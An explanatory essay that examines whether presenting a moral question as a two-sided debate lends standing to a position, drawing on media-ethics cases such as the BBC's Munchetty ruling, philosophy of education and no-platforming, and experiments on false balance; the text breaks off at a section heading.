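# Whether framing a moral position as one side of a debate legitimizes it

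## What the claim says and what "legitimizing" could mean

When a moral question divides people, journalists and teachers often describe two opposed positions without saying which is right. This is called a *two-sided presentation*. AI systems give them too, partly because of the rules their developers set. Critics say the format makes a view that most people would be embarrassed to defend look respectable, because the view appears next to its opposite in the same tone and at about the same length. They usually call this "legitimizing" the view.

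That is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can bear on it. But much of the evidence comes from disputes about facts, mainly climate change and vaccines, and it is unclear how far it applies to moral disputes.

One deliberately easy moral question is whether an employer may refuse to hire someone because of their race. A person who asks a newspaper columnist or a chatbot this question could get any of three answers.

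- A verdict: "No. It is wrong to turn people away from work because of their race."
- A two-sided presentation: "People disagree. Some hold that employers owe every applicant equal consideration. Others hold that a business belongs to its owner, who may choose employees on any grounds."
- A weighted answer, which describes the opposing view but says how it stands: "Some hold that a business belongs to its owner, who may choose employees on any grounds. Few people now defend using that freedom to exclude a race, many countries forbid it, and most moral philosophers think that owning a business gives nobody such a right."

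The weighted answer to a moral question resembles the *weight-of-evidence statement* in science reporting, a sentence added to a two-sided presentation to show which view most experts or most of the evidence supports.

What a study can show depends on which of these it compares. The verdict above never mentions the owner's argument, so a reader who gets the two-sided version instead both meets an argument she may not have known and isn't told what to make of it. If a study compares the two-sided version with silence, any effect may come from merely mentioning the view. The cleanest test of the critics' claim compares the two-sided version with the weighted answer, since both describe the opposing view in the same words but only the weighted answer tells the reader how much weight to give it.

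### Six things that might change

"Legitimize" can refer to at least six different changes in an audience, and a researcher can measure each of them separately.

| What might change | How a researcher could measure it on the hiring question |
|---|---|
| *Perceived prevalence*: the reader's estimate of the share of the public that holds the view | "Out of 100 adults, how many think an employer may do this?" |
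| *Perceived openness*: how far the reader takes the question to be unsettled, so that reasonable people could answer it either way | "Could a reasonable, well-informed person answer yes?" |
| Judgment of the people who hold the view | "Would you be content to work with someone who thinks this?" |
| *Acceptability* of voicing the view: how far the reader thinks someone may say it without deserving censure | "Would a colleague who said this at lunch deserve criticism?" |
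| Agreement | "May an employer do this?" |
| Behavior | Whom the reader hires, reports, votes for or gives money to |

These can change independently, so they don't form a single scale running from prevalence to behavior. A reader might learn from a two-sided article that far more employers defend racial hiring than she had imagined. She may finish it angrier and join a campaign against them. Her estimate of prevalence has then risen and her own view has stayed the same, while her behavior has changed in the opposite direction from what the critics fear.

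A person can think a moral question is open to reasonable disagreement without agreeing with the other side. Many people, for example, are sure of their own answer on abortion and still think a reasonable person could give the other. Voicing a view can also become more acceptable without people thinking better of those who voice it. A firm believer in free speech, for instance, will defend a bigot's right to speak but decline to socialize with him.

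The most worrying combination may be one in which agreement with the position doesn't change. For example, an employer who already prefers white applicants might keep quiet about it because he assumes everyone else would be appalled. If he then reads that "people disagree", he might stop hiding his preference, even though his opinion is the same as before. A study that measured only his opinion, before and after, would record no effect.

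A finding that readers' own opinions did not change leaves most of the claim untested, and a finding that they came to think the view was more common supports only the claim about prevalence. Some shifts also make readers more accurate, as when someone who had badly underestimated how many people hold the view raises their estimate. People who complain that a format legitimizes a view usually assume that the view deserved no more standing than it already had, and the phrase "false balance" depends on that assumption.

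### False balance and two maps of respectable opinion

*False balance* is a two-sided presentation that gives a position more space or standing than its support warrants. The complaint grew out of reporters' habit of quoting someone from each side, because they cannot judge every dispute on deadline and want to avoid charges of bias. Regulators have at times required something similar. Under the Fairness Doctrine, in force from 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to air contrasting views on controversial public matters. Quoting both sides works reasonably well for tax policy but badly when one side has nearly all the evidence. News stories that paired a climate scientist with a doubter made false balance a standard criticism of the press and later a subject of experiments.

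British broadcasting rules require news to show "due" impartiality. Ofcom (2019), the British broadcasting regulator, explains "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the program, so a broadcaster need not represent every argument. Someone must still decide which subjects call for two sides, and the best-known account of how journalists decide this comes from the press scholar Daniel Hallin.

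Hallin set out this model in *The Uncensored War*, his 1986 book on coverage of Vietnam. The press critic Jay Rosen (2009) describes Hallin's diagram as a doughnut. The hole is the sphere of consensus, the ring around it is the sphere of legitimate controversy, and everything beyond the ring is the sphere of deviance. Reporters practice balance only in the ring. In the hole, they voice what they assume everyone believes, and they don't seek opposing views, such as a defense of child labor. They leave out views from beyond the ring or include them only to condemn them.

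In these terms, the view that racial hiring is wrong sits in the hole, and the owner's defense of the practice lies outside the ring. A two-sided presentation moves both into the ring, which is roughly what critics mean by "legitimizing." But Hallin's spheres describe only where journalists place views, which may not be where they belong. In the 1950s, much of the American South would have put segregated hiring in the sphere of consensus. Coverage may also follow opinion, with journalists placing a question in the ring because the public is already divided over it. The critics' claim requires that coverage change opinion, or at least people's sense of what others think.

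The same uncertainty applies to the *Overton window*, which people now take to mean the range of positions on an issue that can be held in public without being treated as unacceptable. Joseph Overton, senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, meant something narrower. According to the center, he was trying to answer prospective donors who wondered why they should fund an organization that cannot pass laws. He replied that politicians can pass only what lies within a narrow range of ideas, and that an outside group can try to change that range.

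Lehman (2009), the center's president, recalls that Overton ranked policies from less free at the bottom to more free at the top, so that nobody would confuse the scale with left and right. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Where the 'Overton Window' Came to Life* describes the brochure he planned, built around a piece of plastic with a slot in it. The plastic could slide over a column of numbers from 0 to 100 to show, for example, 30 to 60 or 20 to 50. Overton called this the "window of political possibilities." His colleagues added his name to it after he died in a plane accident in 2003.

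Popular use of the idea loses two features of the original. First, a policy lies outside the window when a politician who backs it risks losing votes, which is different from whether a private person can voice a moral view without disgrace. Second, the window mostly moves for reasons that have little to do with any one speaker. The Mackinac Center attributes most of its movement to slow changes in social values and norms, and considers it rare for a politician to shift it alone. Lehman does believe that think tanks can move the window by developing ideas and debating them in public, but he has an interest in that claim because he has an institution to fund, and he is describing sustained advocacy. Critics would have to show that a neutral description of two sides can also move the window.

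### What makes balance "false" when the question is moral

On whether the climate is warming, "support" has a fairly plain meaning, because there are measurements and people who have spent their careers studying them. No instrument can measure whether racial discrimination is wrong, so anyone who claims false balance on a moral question needs another account of support. The candidates are public agreement, agreement among ethicists, the strength of the reasons on each side, and law and human rights.

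Philosophers of education have worked on this problem in detail, because a teacher deciding whether to take a side in class is in much the same position as a reporter. Their debate centers on the work of Michael Hand of the University of Birmingham. *Reading Task Controversial Issue* (2026), a study guide to his work, sets out the three criteria he compares. On the behavioral criterion, a question is controversial if people in fact disagree about it. The political criterion is based on the public values of a liberal democracy, which brings it close to law and human rights. Hand prefers the epistemic criterion, on which a question is controversial only if each side's view is rationally defensible. He objects to the behavioral criterion because some people will dispute almost anything, and teachers still teach that the earth is not flat.

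Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, explains that the epistemic criterion requires teachers to try to persuade pupils of what we know to be true and talk them out of what we know to be false. Teachers should explain claims that are neither, but have enough support to be live options, without pushing pupils either way. Applied to morality, this rule sorts standards into three groups, and Hand (2020), in *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, gives an example of each. "Keep your promises" is justified, "Do not eat meat" is controversial because the arguments for and against it are inconclusive, and "Do not engage in homosexual acts" is unjustified. Hand in effect makes the charge of false balance about morality when he writes that presenting a justified or unjustified standard as a matter of reasonable disagreement is "tantamount to deception."

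Hand also argues, in Tillson's reconstruction, that pupils who watch a teacher stay neutral on a claim with compelling support will conclude that evidence does not settle what one should believe. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith replied that pupils draw no such conclusion, just as they don't conclude that a math problem has no solution when a teacher withholds it. Tillson agrees with them. All four are reasoning without data about whether pupils would see the question as open, which could be tested by asking pupils.

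Tillson keeps the criterion for a narrower class of claims, those where it matters a great deal that people believe correctly. For example, a doctor who knew that smoking causes cancer and never volunteered it would have done wrong, whatever patients inferred from the silence. Racial discrimination in hiring seems to merit the same treatment, given what it does to the people it excludes. On this argument, presenting two sides can be wrong even if it changes nobody's mind, because it withholds something people need.

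Hand concedes that a teacher may let a settled question *feel* open so that pupils can work their way to the answer. The teacher can close the question again in the next lesson, whereas a newspaper reader usually has only the one article.

The standards lead to the same conclusion about the hiring question. Hardly anyone in public life defends racial exclusion, ethicists overwhelmingly reject it, the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 and international human rights treaties forbid it, and the arguments for it are poor. But "may" can mean "is it morally permissible?" or "should the law permit it?", and some libertarians who find racial hiring contemptible still think the law should leave owners free to do it. A two-sided presentation that quotes them on the moral question uses their arguments to support a conclusion they reject.

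Affirmative action, the practice of giving some weight to membership of a disadvantaged group in hiring or admissions, is a harder case. Americans are split over it, in proportions that vary with how polls word the question. Ethicists have published on both sides since the 1970s. The law varies by place and time. The United Nations convention against racial discrimination, adopted in 1965, allows special measures to help disadvantaged groups, while the US Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at two universities in 2023. That ruling changed what American colleges could do, but it didn't make any moral argument better or worse.

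Both sides of the affirmative action debate usually start from the premise that racial exclusion is wrong. Opponents hold that an employer who prefers a minority applicant has refused someone else because of race, so the flat "no" to the hiring question covers this case too. Defenders hold that the wrong lies in subordinating a group, and that a policy meant to undo subordination is not wrong in that way. Neither reading looks indefensible, which would make affirmative action controversial on Hand's criterion as well as by the number of people who disagree about it. Only a standard tied to the law of one place would make the question closed. People also dispute whom such policies help and by how much, so a report that treats both sides' values fairly can still present a false balance on the facts.

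The strength of reasons and a head count can conflict more sharply than this. In *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue*, Hand argues that moral objections to homosexuality are rationally indefensible, so a teacher should not present the matter as open. Many millions of people disagree, in many places a majority, and some countries' laws support them.

Strength of reasons seems the right standard in principle, because it is what "warrants" means in the definition of false balance. Public opinion and law are proxies for it, and both once supported segregated hiring in parts of the United States. But there is no neutral judge of the reasons. A religious conservative will say that Hand has called his own side's arguments the good ones. Tillson worries about teachers who can claim only borrowed authority, and wants experts to agree before teachers take a side. That works for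 chemistry, but in ethics people dispute who the experts are and whether there are any.

In *Directing moral inquiry* (2020), Hand rejects the objections that all moral standards are controversial and that sorting them asks too much of teachers, and he still defends the criterion in *Revisited* (2026). Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, thinks the whole debate over criteria rests on false assumptions. A test of the legitimization claim can avoid this dispute by using questions on which all the standards agree. On racial hiring, the charge of false balance holds under any of them. On affirmative action, by contrast, a rise in perceived openness may only mean that readers have noticed a real disagreement.

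### The BBC's ruling on Naga Munchetty

In 2019 the BBC had to decide in public whether racism falls under its duty of impartiality. That July, President Trump wrote that four Democratic congresswomen from ethnic minorities should "go back" to the places they came from. All four were US citizens, and three were born in the United States. On *BBC Breakfast*, the presenter Naga Munchetty said that every time someone had told her, as a woman of color, to go back to where she came from, "that was embedded in racism." She added that she was not accusing anyone of anything. Her co-presenter, Dan Walker, asked how she felt when she heard it from the president, and she said she was furious. When he then asked whether Trump's use of such language legitimized its use by others, she answered, "Yes, yes."

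In September, the BBC's Executive Complaints Unit partly upheld a viewer's complaint. Press Gazette (2019) reported that the unit found it "entirely legitimate" for Munchetty to talk about her own experience of racism. It faulted her for also discussing the possible motive and potential consequences of the president's words, because "judgements of that kind are for the audience to make." Judging by the transcript Ofcom printed, the consequence she had discussed was legitimization.

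Forty-four media and entertainment figures from ethnic minorities signed an open letter saying that racism is "not a valid opinion" on which anyone can or should be impartial. On September 30 the director-general, Tony Hall, overturned the ruling. Diversity UK's *BBC DG overturns ECU Naga Munchetty ruling* (2019) reproduces his email to staff, in which he wrote, "Racism is racism and the BBC is not impartial on the topic." The reason he gave for the reversal was more modest, that he did not think her words were "sufficient" to merit even a partial finding against her.

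Ofcom, which had received 18 complaints, mostly about the original ruling, concluded a week later that Munchetty's experience of racism was not a matter of political controversy. The rule against presenters giving opinions on such matters therefore did not apply. Ofcom also said that a news item about language "widely understood as racist" does not need a contributor to defend that language. It would expect other viewpoints or some context when a program criticizes a politician's actions, but it found enough of both in this program, which had included a clip of Trump and an interview with a supporter. Ofcom also criticized the BBC for not publishing the full reasoning of either the unit or Hall. The following July, Bakhurst (2020) told the BBC in *BBC complaints handling* that Ofcom had revised its requirements on what the BBC must publish about complaints.

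The complaints unit, Hall and Ofcom all placed opposition to racism in Hallin's sphere of consensus, and nobody in the affair proposed balancing an attack on racism with a defense of it. They disagreed about how far a presenter could go in applying that principle to a particular man and remark. Ofcom's test for the remark, "widely understood as racist," depends on public agreement, so it helps least when the public is divided over whether the word applies. In the interview that led to the exchange, Trump's supporter had conceded that Trump's words were wrong and "could be perceived as racist," but denied that Trump was a racist.

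## Arguments that debate itself lends a position standing, and the replies

The people who argued over Naga Munchetty's remarks agreed that a broadcaster need not invite anyone to defend racism. They didn't have to explain why, and the reason isn't obvious, since the defender would presumably lose the argument. Several philosophers have offered reasons, most of which would apply even if the defender lost badly.

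### What an invitation is evidence of

In *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, Levy (2019) defends *no-platforming*, the practice of refusing people a place to speak because of their views. He relies on *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how someone came to a belief and how reliable they are, rather than about the subject itself. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill, and one works out that each owes £34 while the other gets £36. Each should become less sure of her sum because the other is about as good at arithmetic, even though neither has learned anything new about the prices.

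Levy's argument then runs as follows.

1. A respected venue picks a few speakers from a large number of possible ones.
2. Its invitation is therefore evidence that the speaker is competent and sincere, and that her opinion deserves a respectful hearing.
3. A reasonable audience gives that evidence some weight.
4. If the host knows that her view is false, the host also knows that this evidence will mislead.
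5. Rebutting her arguments leaves the evidence in place, because the rebuttal concerns her claims and the invitation vouches for her.
6. The host therefore has a reason to refuse her, and sometimes the reason is strong enough to decide the matter.

How much credibility a platform gives a speaker depends on the venue. Anyone can climb on a soapbox in Hyde Park, so doing it gives a speaker none. Netflix gave a little credibility to *Root Cause*, a documentary that blamed root-canal treatment for cancer, and a university would have given it much more. An audience can discount a university's invitation if it learns that the speaker made a large donation to the university or is the dean's cousin. The journal version of the argument, *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming* (Levy 2019), claims only a "powerful consideration" in favor of refusing some speakers.

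Step 5 matters most, because the usual advice about bad speech is to answer it. Veber (2021), in *The Epistemology of No Platforming*, disputes that step with the example of a university that invites a flat-earther to speak. He says that the invitation only *implicates* that the speaker is credible, meaning that it suggests this without stating it. "Some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there, but a speaker can cancel the suggestion by adding "in fact, all of them have." A university can likewise announce that it thinks the earth is round and wants students to practice finding the errors. Veber also cites Gene Ray, who spoke at MIT in 2002 about his "Time Cube" theory of the universe. Anyone impressed by the invitation could learn that Ray wasn't credible by looking up the theory.

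Veber seems right that a host can cancel the suggestion, but simply presenting both sides doesn't cancel it. The weighted answer to the hiring question does cancel it, because it includes how little support the owner's argument has. If Levy is right, some of the added credibility should remain after that extra sentence, but on Veber's account a clear enough sentence should remove it.

Levy's argument also applies better to invited speakers than to articles. A sentence such as "Others hold that a business belongs to its owner" names nobody, so readers have no one to credit with expertise. They can still infer that an editor chose this view from among many because it seemed worth including.

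### An illustration with numbers

How much a reader should infer depends on the editor's habits. The numbers here are invented and serve only as an illustration.

A reader gives 10% to the hiring question being open. She then reads a two-sided presentation of it from source A, which she knows presents two sides on 90% of open questions and 10% of settled ones. Out of 100 questions like this one, she expects 10 to be open and 90 settled. Source A would present two sides on 9 of the open ones and 9 of the settled ones. Half of its two-sided presentations therefore concern open questions, so her 10% should rise to 50%. In the notation of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

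P(open | two-sided) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

Source B presents two sides on 90% of open questions and 90% of settled ones, which comes to 9 open questions and 81 settled ones. Of those 90 questions, 10% are open, the same share as among all the questions, so she learns nothing from the two-sided presentation about whether the question is open.

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
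| Presents two sides on open questions | 90% | 90% |
| Presents two sides on settled questions | 10% | 90% |
| Reader's figure after a two-sided presentation | 50% | 10% |
| Reader's figure after a verdict | about 1% | 10% |

If a source gives verdicts on some moral questions, readers can learn more from its balance on the others. When Tony Hall wrote that the BBC is not impartial about racism, he gave audiences a reason to read more into its impartiality elsewhere. An attentive reader who sees an outlet condemn racial discrimination in hiring but run a balanced piece on another form of discrimination can infer that the outlet considers the second question less settled.

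Source A doesn't push its readers toward thinking that moral questions in general are open. Its two-sided presentations raise a reader's estimate of the chance that a question is open, but its verdicts lower it, so her average over the 100 questions stays at 10%. She goes wrong when she misjudges how a source usually presents questions. If she mistakes source B for source A, she will give a 50% chance of being open to each of a group of questions of which only 10% are open.

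The calculation also assumes that the source decides whether to present a question as a debate by whether the question is open. If an editor instead adds an opposing view whenever a subject draws complaints, readers mainly learn which subjects draw complaints. They may reasonably raise their estimate of how many people hold the opposing view, but they learn little about whether it is defensible.

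### Moves that nobody challenges

In Levy's argument, the audience infers something from what the host has done. If the philosopher David Lewis was right about conversation, people can also start treating a question as open without inferring anything.

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compares a conversation to a baseball game. Each has a running score that determines which moves are correct. The score of a conversation includes what the speakers take for granted and which possibilities they treat as live. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, but the score of a conversation tends to shift so that whatever someone has just said becomes acceptable. Lewis calls this *accommodation*.

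Suppose the chair of a panel asks, "When may an employer turn someone away because of their race?" The question presupposes that an employer sometimes may. If the panelists begin suggesting cases, they have accepted this for the discussion, though nobody argued for it. On Lewis's account, the presupposition is accepted only if nobody objects, so a panelist can block it by answering "Never".

Lewis's conversational score includes what is permissible as well as what is presupposed. In his example, a master makes an act permissible for a slave by saying that it is. This works only because the master has authority over the slave, and a newspaper has no such authority over employers.

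Mary Kate McGowan, a philosopher at Wellesley College, argues that speech can change what is permissible even when the speaker has no authority. She starts from J. L. Austin's idea of an *exercitive*, speech that exercises a power, such as a chief executive's declaration that the company will approve no more overtime. McGowan (2004) argues that ordinary remarks also change what is permissible in a conversation, even if the speaker doesn't intend it and the hearers don't notice. Her later paper *On Covert Exercitives* extends the idea beyond conversation. Her 2019 book *Just Words* applies it to bigotry. On this account, a casual sexist remark at work might make it more permissible to treat women as inferiors there.

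Critics resist the extension. Wodak (2024), in *Regulating speech*, calls her account of exercitives interesting but doubts that it can explain the harm. People can dismiss a remark, talk over it or ignore it, and it is hard to see what norm the speaker has imposed on them when they do. Lewis's score also belongs to one conversation. A remark over lunch might make similar remarks easier for the rest of the meal without making it any more permissible to reject an applicant that afternoon. The theory better supports claims about which views are acceptable to voice among the people present than claims about how those people will act.

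Lewis also observed that the boundary of live possibilities moves outward easily and inward only with difficulty, though he admitted that he didn't know why. This may explain why critics feel that merely holding the debate is a defeat. In his example, an official with an embarrassing secret says that he must either destroy the evidence or claim that he acted to stop Communism. Someone replies that he could put the public interest first for once. The official had been ignoring that possibility, and now he can't. On the hiring question, someone who says "we aren't even considering that" after a colleague has raised the owner's argument may sound evasive, although nobody would have thought so a minute earlier.

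He gave this feeling no authority, writing that a change that is hard to reverse need not bring us closer to the truth. A person who called racial hiring out of the question before the colleague spoke was not mistaken. The colleague's argument is the only thing they have heard since that bears on whether racial hiring is wrong, and it may be a poor argument.

A two-sided presentation fits Lewis's pattern only in part, because each position in it has an opponent. The assumption that reasonable people take sides on the matter goes unchallenged. Although a panelist can object to that assumption, a newspaper reader can do so only privately.

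People who defend such debates often reply that discussing a view is different from endorsing it. In Lewis's example, two people plan in detail how to steal plutonium from a reprocessing plant, to show that the plant needs better security, while taking it for granted that they will never do it. But Lewis adds that each might secretly hope to recruit the other. The distinction is sound, but it mostly misses the critics' complaint. They can accept that an editor disagrees with the owner's argument and still object that, by printing it, she has told readers it is worth considering.

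### Refusing to treat a question as open

In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe complained that English moral philosophers since Henry Sidgwick had left it open to debate whether a court might rightly punish an innocent person for some great benefit. She wrote of someone who thinks, in advance, that the judicial execution of an innocent person is open to question, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind."

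Anscombe argues that some acts are unjust whatever they might achieve, and that a just person rules them out before weighing costs and benefits. In her view, anyone who weighs such an act has already gone wrong, even if they then reject it. An employer who lists the advantages and disadvantages of rejecting black applicants would therefore have a moral failing even if he went on to hire them. Her criticism applies to people who consider such acts "in advance", but in a footnote she allowed that a person who wavers in a real emergency is merely a normally tempted human being.

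*Two Cases of Moral Corruption* takes Anscombe to be excluding such people from philosophical discussion. But her phrase "quite excluded from consideration" refers to the execution, and she says only that she does not want to argue with the person. She was willing to argue against the view. In 1956 she opposed Oxford's plan to give Harry Truman an honorary degree, and she published a pamphlet explaining why the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was murder.

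Anscombe's principle risks encouraging dogmatism. A segregationist in the 1950s could have said that anyone who questioned segregation showed a corrupt mind, and so avoided arguments he needed to hear. The principle helps only people who are right about which questions to treat as closed. It also concerns people deciding what to do, which newspaper readers usually aren't. A historian, for example, can study defenses of slavery closely without considering whether to own a slave.

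Jeremy Fantl, of the University of Calgary, also defends refusing to engage with some arguments, but he bases this on a theory of knowledge. In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, a summary of his 2018 book, he says that being open-minded toward an argument requires being willing to change one's mind in response to it. He thinks a person can sometimes know that a conclusion is false even though she can't find the flaw in an argument for it, and that being willing to be persuaded would then mean being willing to exchange knowledge for error. He is also wary of engaging closed-mindedly, because that tends to involve pretending to be persuadable, so there is often no good way to engage. He argues that it is wrong to invite a campus speaker if some students would see the invitation as a betrayal.

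Veber thinks listening is safer than this suggests. Someone in the ancient world who heard Zeno's argument that nothing moves, and couldn't refute it, still had overwhelming evidence that things move. She could listen openly, keep her belief and conclude that one of Zeno's premises must be false. In reply to the worry about pretense, McCormick (2024) argues in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* that people can engage closed-mindedly without any troubling deception, and that they have good reason to do so when false and harmful beliefs are spreading.

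The weighted answer supports her on this point, since its writer states the opposing argument without pretending to be undecided. Fantl's objection applies more strongly to a two-sided presentation by someone who regards the question as settled. Michael Hand accuses teachers of deception on much the same grounds.

### What the targets lose

Jeremy Waldron's argument is about the people whose standing is under discussion. In *Dignity and Defamation*, his 2009 Holmes Lectures at Harvard, he defended laws against hate speech. He argued that members of a society owe one another an assurance that each can live free of fear, discrimination and violence. This assurance is a fragile public good. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Waldron, no state can provide it alone, because people also need to know that ordinary citizens will play their part. Public hate speech weakens the assurance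 by showing its targets that some citizens will not.

Waldron wants to protect the status of "an ordinary member of society in good standing," as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Harm in Hate Speech*. In Eurozine's *The harm of hate speech*, he adds that we cannot assume this status is secure in communities with histories of injustice.

His argument can hold even if no reader changes her mind. A black applicant who reads that "people disagree" about whether an employer may reject her for her race has reason to wonder whether her next interviewer thinks the question is open, even if she finds the owner's argument unpersuasive. She might apply for fewer jobs as a result. None of the six outcomes, from perceived prevalence to behavior, quite captures her loss of confidence, but a researcher could measure it by asking applicants how fairly they expect employers to treat them.

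But Waldron was writing about hate speech, and a two-sided presentation is usually polite. He relies on the claim that Western democracies have settled how race bears on a person's civic status. In *Hate Speech, Public Assurance*, the legal scholar Blasi argues that this claim is harder to maintain when dissenters offer propositions instead of epithets, and that calmly expressed noxious ideas challenge Waldron more than he recognizes. In his 2012 book, Waldron favored leaving people a lawful, moderate way to express much the same opinions. Critics who use his argument against a sober two-sided article are therefore extending it beyond what he defended.

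The extension has some plausibility. A calm statement in a respected newspaper might unsettle the applicant more than a slur on a wall, because she can't dismiss its author as a crank. But the argument alone can't establish that it has this effect. If many local employers do hold the view, she may also be better off knowing.

### Mill's case for hearing false opinions

The classic reply to these arguments is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues from what people lose when they suppress an opinion, so he doesn't need to deny that a hearing gives it some standing. If the opinion is true, they lose the chance to correct a mistake, and if it is false, they lose the "clearer perception and livelier impression of truth" that comes from its collision with error. People who never hear a challenge may keep repeating that hiring by race is wrong but forget why, and a clever opponent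 could then catch them unprepared.

Mill also thought that people should hear an opinion from someone who believes it, because a teacher's summary and refutation wouldn't bring it into "real contact" with their minds. Veber agrees that this contact matters but thinks a good actor can provide it. The philosopher William Lycan once spent a semester pretending to believe that mind and body are separate substances, and defended the theory as energetically as he could.

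An experiment gives Mill some support on sincerity. Peters and Nottelmann (2021), in *Weighing the costs*, describe a 2001 study by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues in which 47 people discussed, in groups, how much compensation to give an accident victim. One member of each group worked for the researchers and argued from a script for a high figure. Participants who took her for a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts on both sides than those who knew the researchers had assigned her to play devil's advocate, though her arguments were the same. The study was small, the disagreement was over a sum of money, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone came to regard the dissenting position as more respectable.

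If Mill is right that people should hear arguments from those who believe them, his defense supports hosting a live advocate much more than it supports a reporter's summary. A line such as "Others hold that a business belongs to its owner" gives readers little of the contact with an opposing view that he wanted. But an invitation also lends the most credibility to the advocate who could provide that contact, so the benefit Mill describes and the harm Levy describes tend to increase together.

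Mill himself accepted that the effect of an opinion depends on the setting. He thought anyone should be free to hold that corn dealers starve the poor, but that a person who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house is inciting the mob.

### Who closes a question, and what refusal signals

"No platform" became a slogan in the 1970s, when Britain's National Union of Students barred student unions from hosting speakers from the National Front, a fascist party. In *No Platforming*, Simpson and Srinivasan (2018) argue that liberals can sometimes accept the practice, because universities already select speech by its content whenever academics mark a thesis, choose a syllabus or reject an article. They say turning away a speaker can serve the same purpose if it upholds a discipline's standards and denies "apparent credibility or symbolic esteem" to someone who falls far below them.

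This makes some cases easy. A Holocaust denier doesn't meet the standards of historians, and scholars in other disciplines don't support him either. Students who block an economist because she opposes progressive welfare programs override the judgment of her colleagues, who may disagree with her but consider her competent.

Moral questions are harder cases because disciplines disagree about which ones are settled. Simpson and Srinivasan note that gender studies treats the permissibility of homosexuality as settled, while a sizeable share of theologians and philosophers regard it as open. Even philosophers, who see themselves as willing to debate anything, would probably dismiss a colleague who defended slavery. The argument assumes that moral expertise exists. Simpson and Srinivasan acknowledge that they can't fully defend this assumption, but they find it plausible that someone who has studied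 the history of slavery is better placed to judge whether it is permissible.

Their argument also applies only to universities. They accept that flat-earthers may argue their view in public, and a newspaper editor choosing which views to print has no academic discipline's standards to apply. Veber adds that even on campus, the experts might want to hear the outsider. If a petition stops an astronomy department from holding a debate with a flat-earther it invited, the petitioners have overruled the experts whose authority they meant to protect.

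Refusal also affects what people believe. Veber points out that flat-earthers treat their exclusion from scientific debate as proof that they are right. Peters and Nottelmann argue that when a university turns dissenters away, the public has less reason to trust the consensus that remains. They think this harm is greatest on moral and political subjects, where strong feelings are most likely to distort a host's judgment that a view is worthless. They conclude that inviting dissenters and refusing them both harm knowledge, and that no general principle yet shows which does more harm.

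Whether an issue is settled may not determine whether no-platforming is justified either. *Not up for debate* (2026) identifies reasons for no-platforming that apply when an issue is unsettled, and reasons against it that apply when an issue is settled.

Levy conceded part of this when replying to readers below his article. He agreed that a rejected speaker can point to the rejection as higher-order evidence in her own favor. But he also noted that creationists seek debates with famous scientists so that they can say they took part. He guessed that whether rejection or debate confers more legitimacy was "in part an empirical question," and that the answer might differ from issue to issue.

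## Experiments on balanced coverage of factual disputes

For about twenty years, researchers have tested how balanced coverage affects readers, nearly always on questions of fact. In a typical experiment, some people read an article that quotes both sides, others read a different article or none, and everyone then answers the same questions. Most experiments measure *perceived consensus*, which here means how much participants think experts agree. Some also measure participants' own beliefs about vaccines or the climate, which an article can leave unchanged even when it changes perceived consensus.

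### Two comments beside a complete count

According to Levy, an audience reasonably treats an invitation as evidence about the speaker. Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, designed experiments that gave readers no reason to make a similar inference about the two experts he quoted. He told readers how many experts were on each side and how he had chosen those two.

For one experiment in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) recruited 402 Americans online and analyzed the answers of 393. Each participant saw one of four statements on which a University of Chicago panel of leading economists had voted.

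| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times raises consumer welfare | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why median US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would clearly hurt low-skilled workers' chances of getting a job | 38% | 27% | 36% |

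The control group saw only the percentages for their statement. The other participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side. On the carbon tax, one economist wrote, "This is as clear as economics gets," while the other thought a sufficient tax was not feasible worldwide.

Everyone then rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the chance that two panelists picked at random would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. The percentages were enough to answer all three questions. For example, the chance that two panelists share an opinion on the carbon tax is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%. On the minimum wage it is about 35%.

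People who had read the comments saw less difference between the questions on which economists agreed and those on which they were divided. Nearly all of the change came from the questions about the carbon tax and taxi fares, where the comments made people see less agreement. They were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on those two questions to guide government policy. Both effects were small, accounting for roughly 3% of the variation in perceived agreement and 2% of the variation in the answers about policy.

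The evidence was strongest for the general rating of agreement. It was weakest, and not statistically significant, for the prediction about 20 more economists, which readers could nearly copy from the table. Readers probably read the count correctly, but their impression of how united the experts were seems to have changed.

Koehler got a similar result with film reviews in three versions of an experiment, with 796 people in total. Participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated each film's overall score out of 100. Critics had mostly praised five of the films and disagreed about the other five. Some participants also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labeled as such.

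In the first version, people who saw only the counts gave the praised films an average of 90.0 and the others 54.6, a gap of 35.4 points. Among those who also saw the excerpts, the gap was 34.3. In the third version, participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score, and the gap fell from 35.1 points to 30.5. After adjusting for how each person used the scale, Koehler put the loss of discrimination between the two sets of films at 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 in the three versions. These figures are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of scores within them. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Koehler suspects that the effect is larger in ordinary news, where a quotation draws more attention than a statistic.

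He also excluded participants whose ratings barely separated the praised films from the others. Since the excerpts were supposed to produce such ratings, excluding these participants may have hidden part of the effect.

### Why the count did not help

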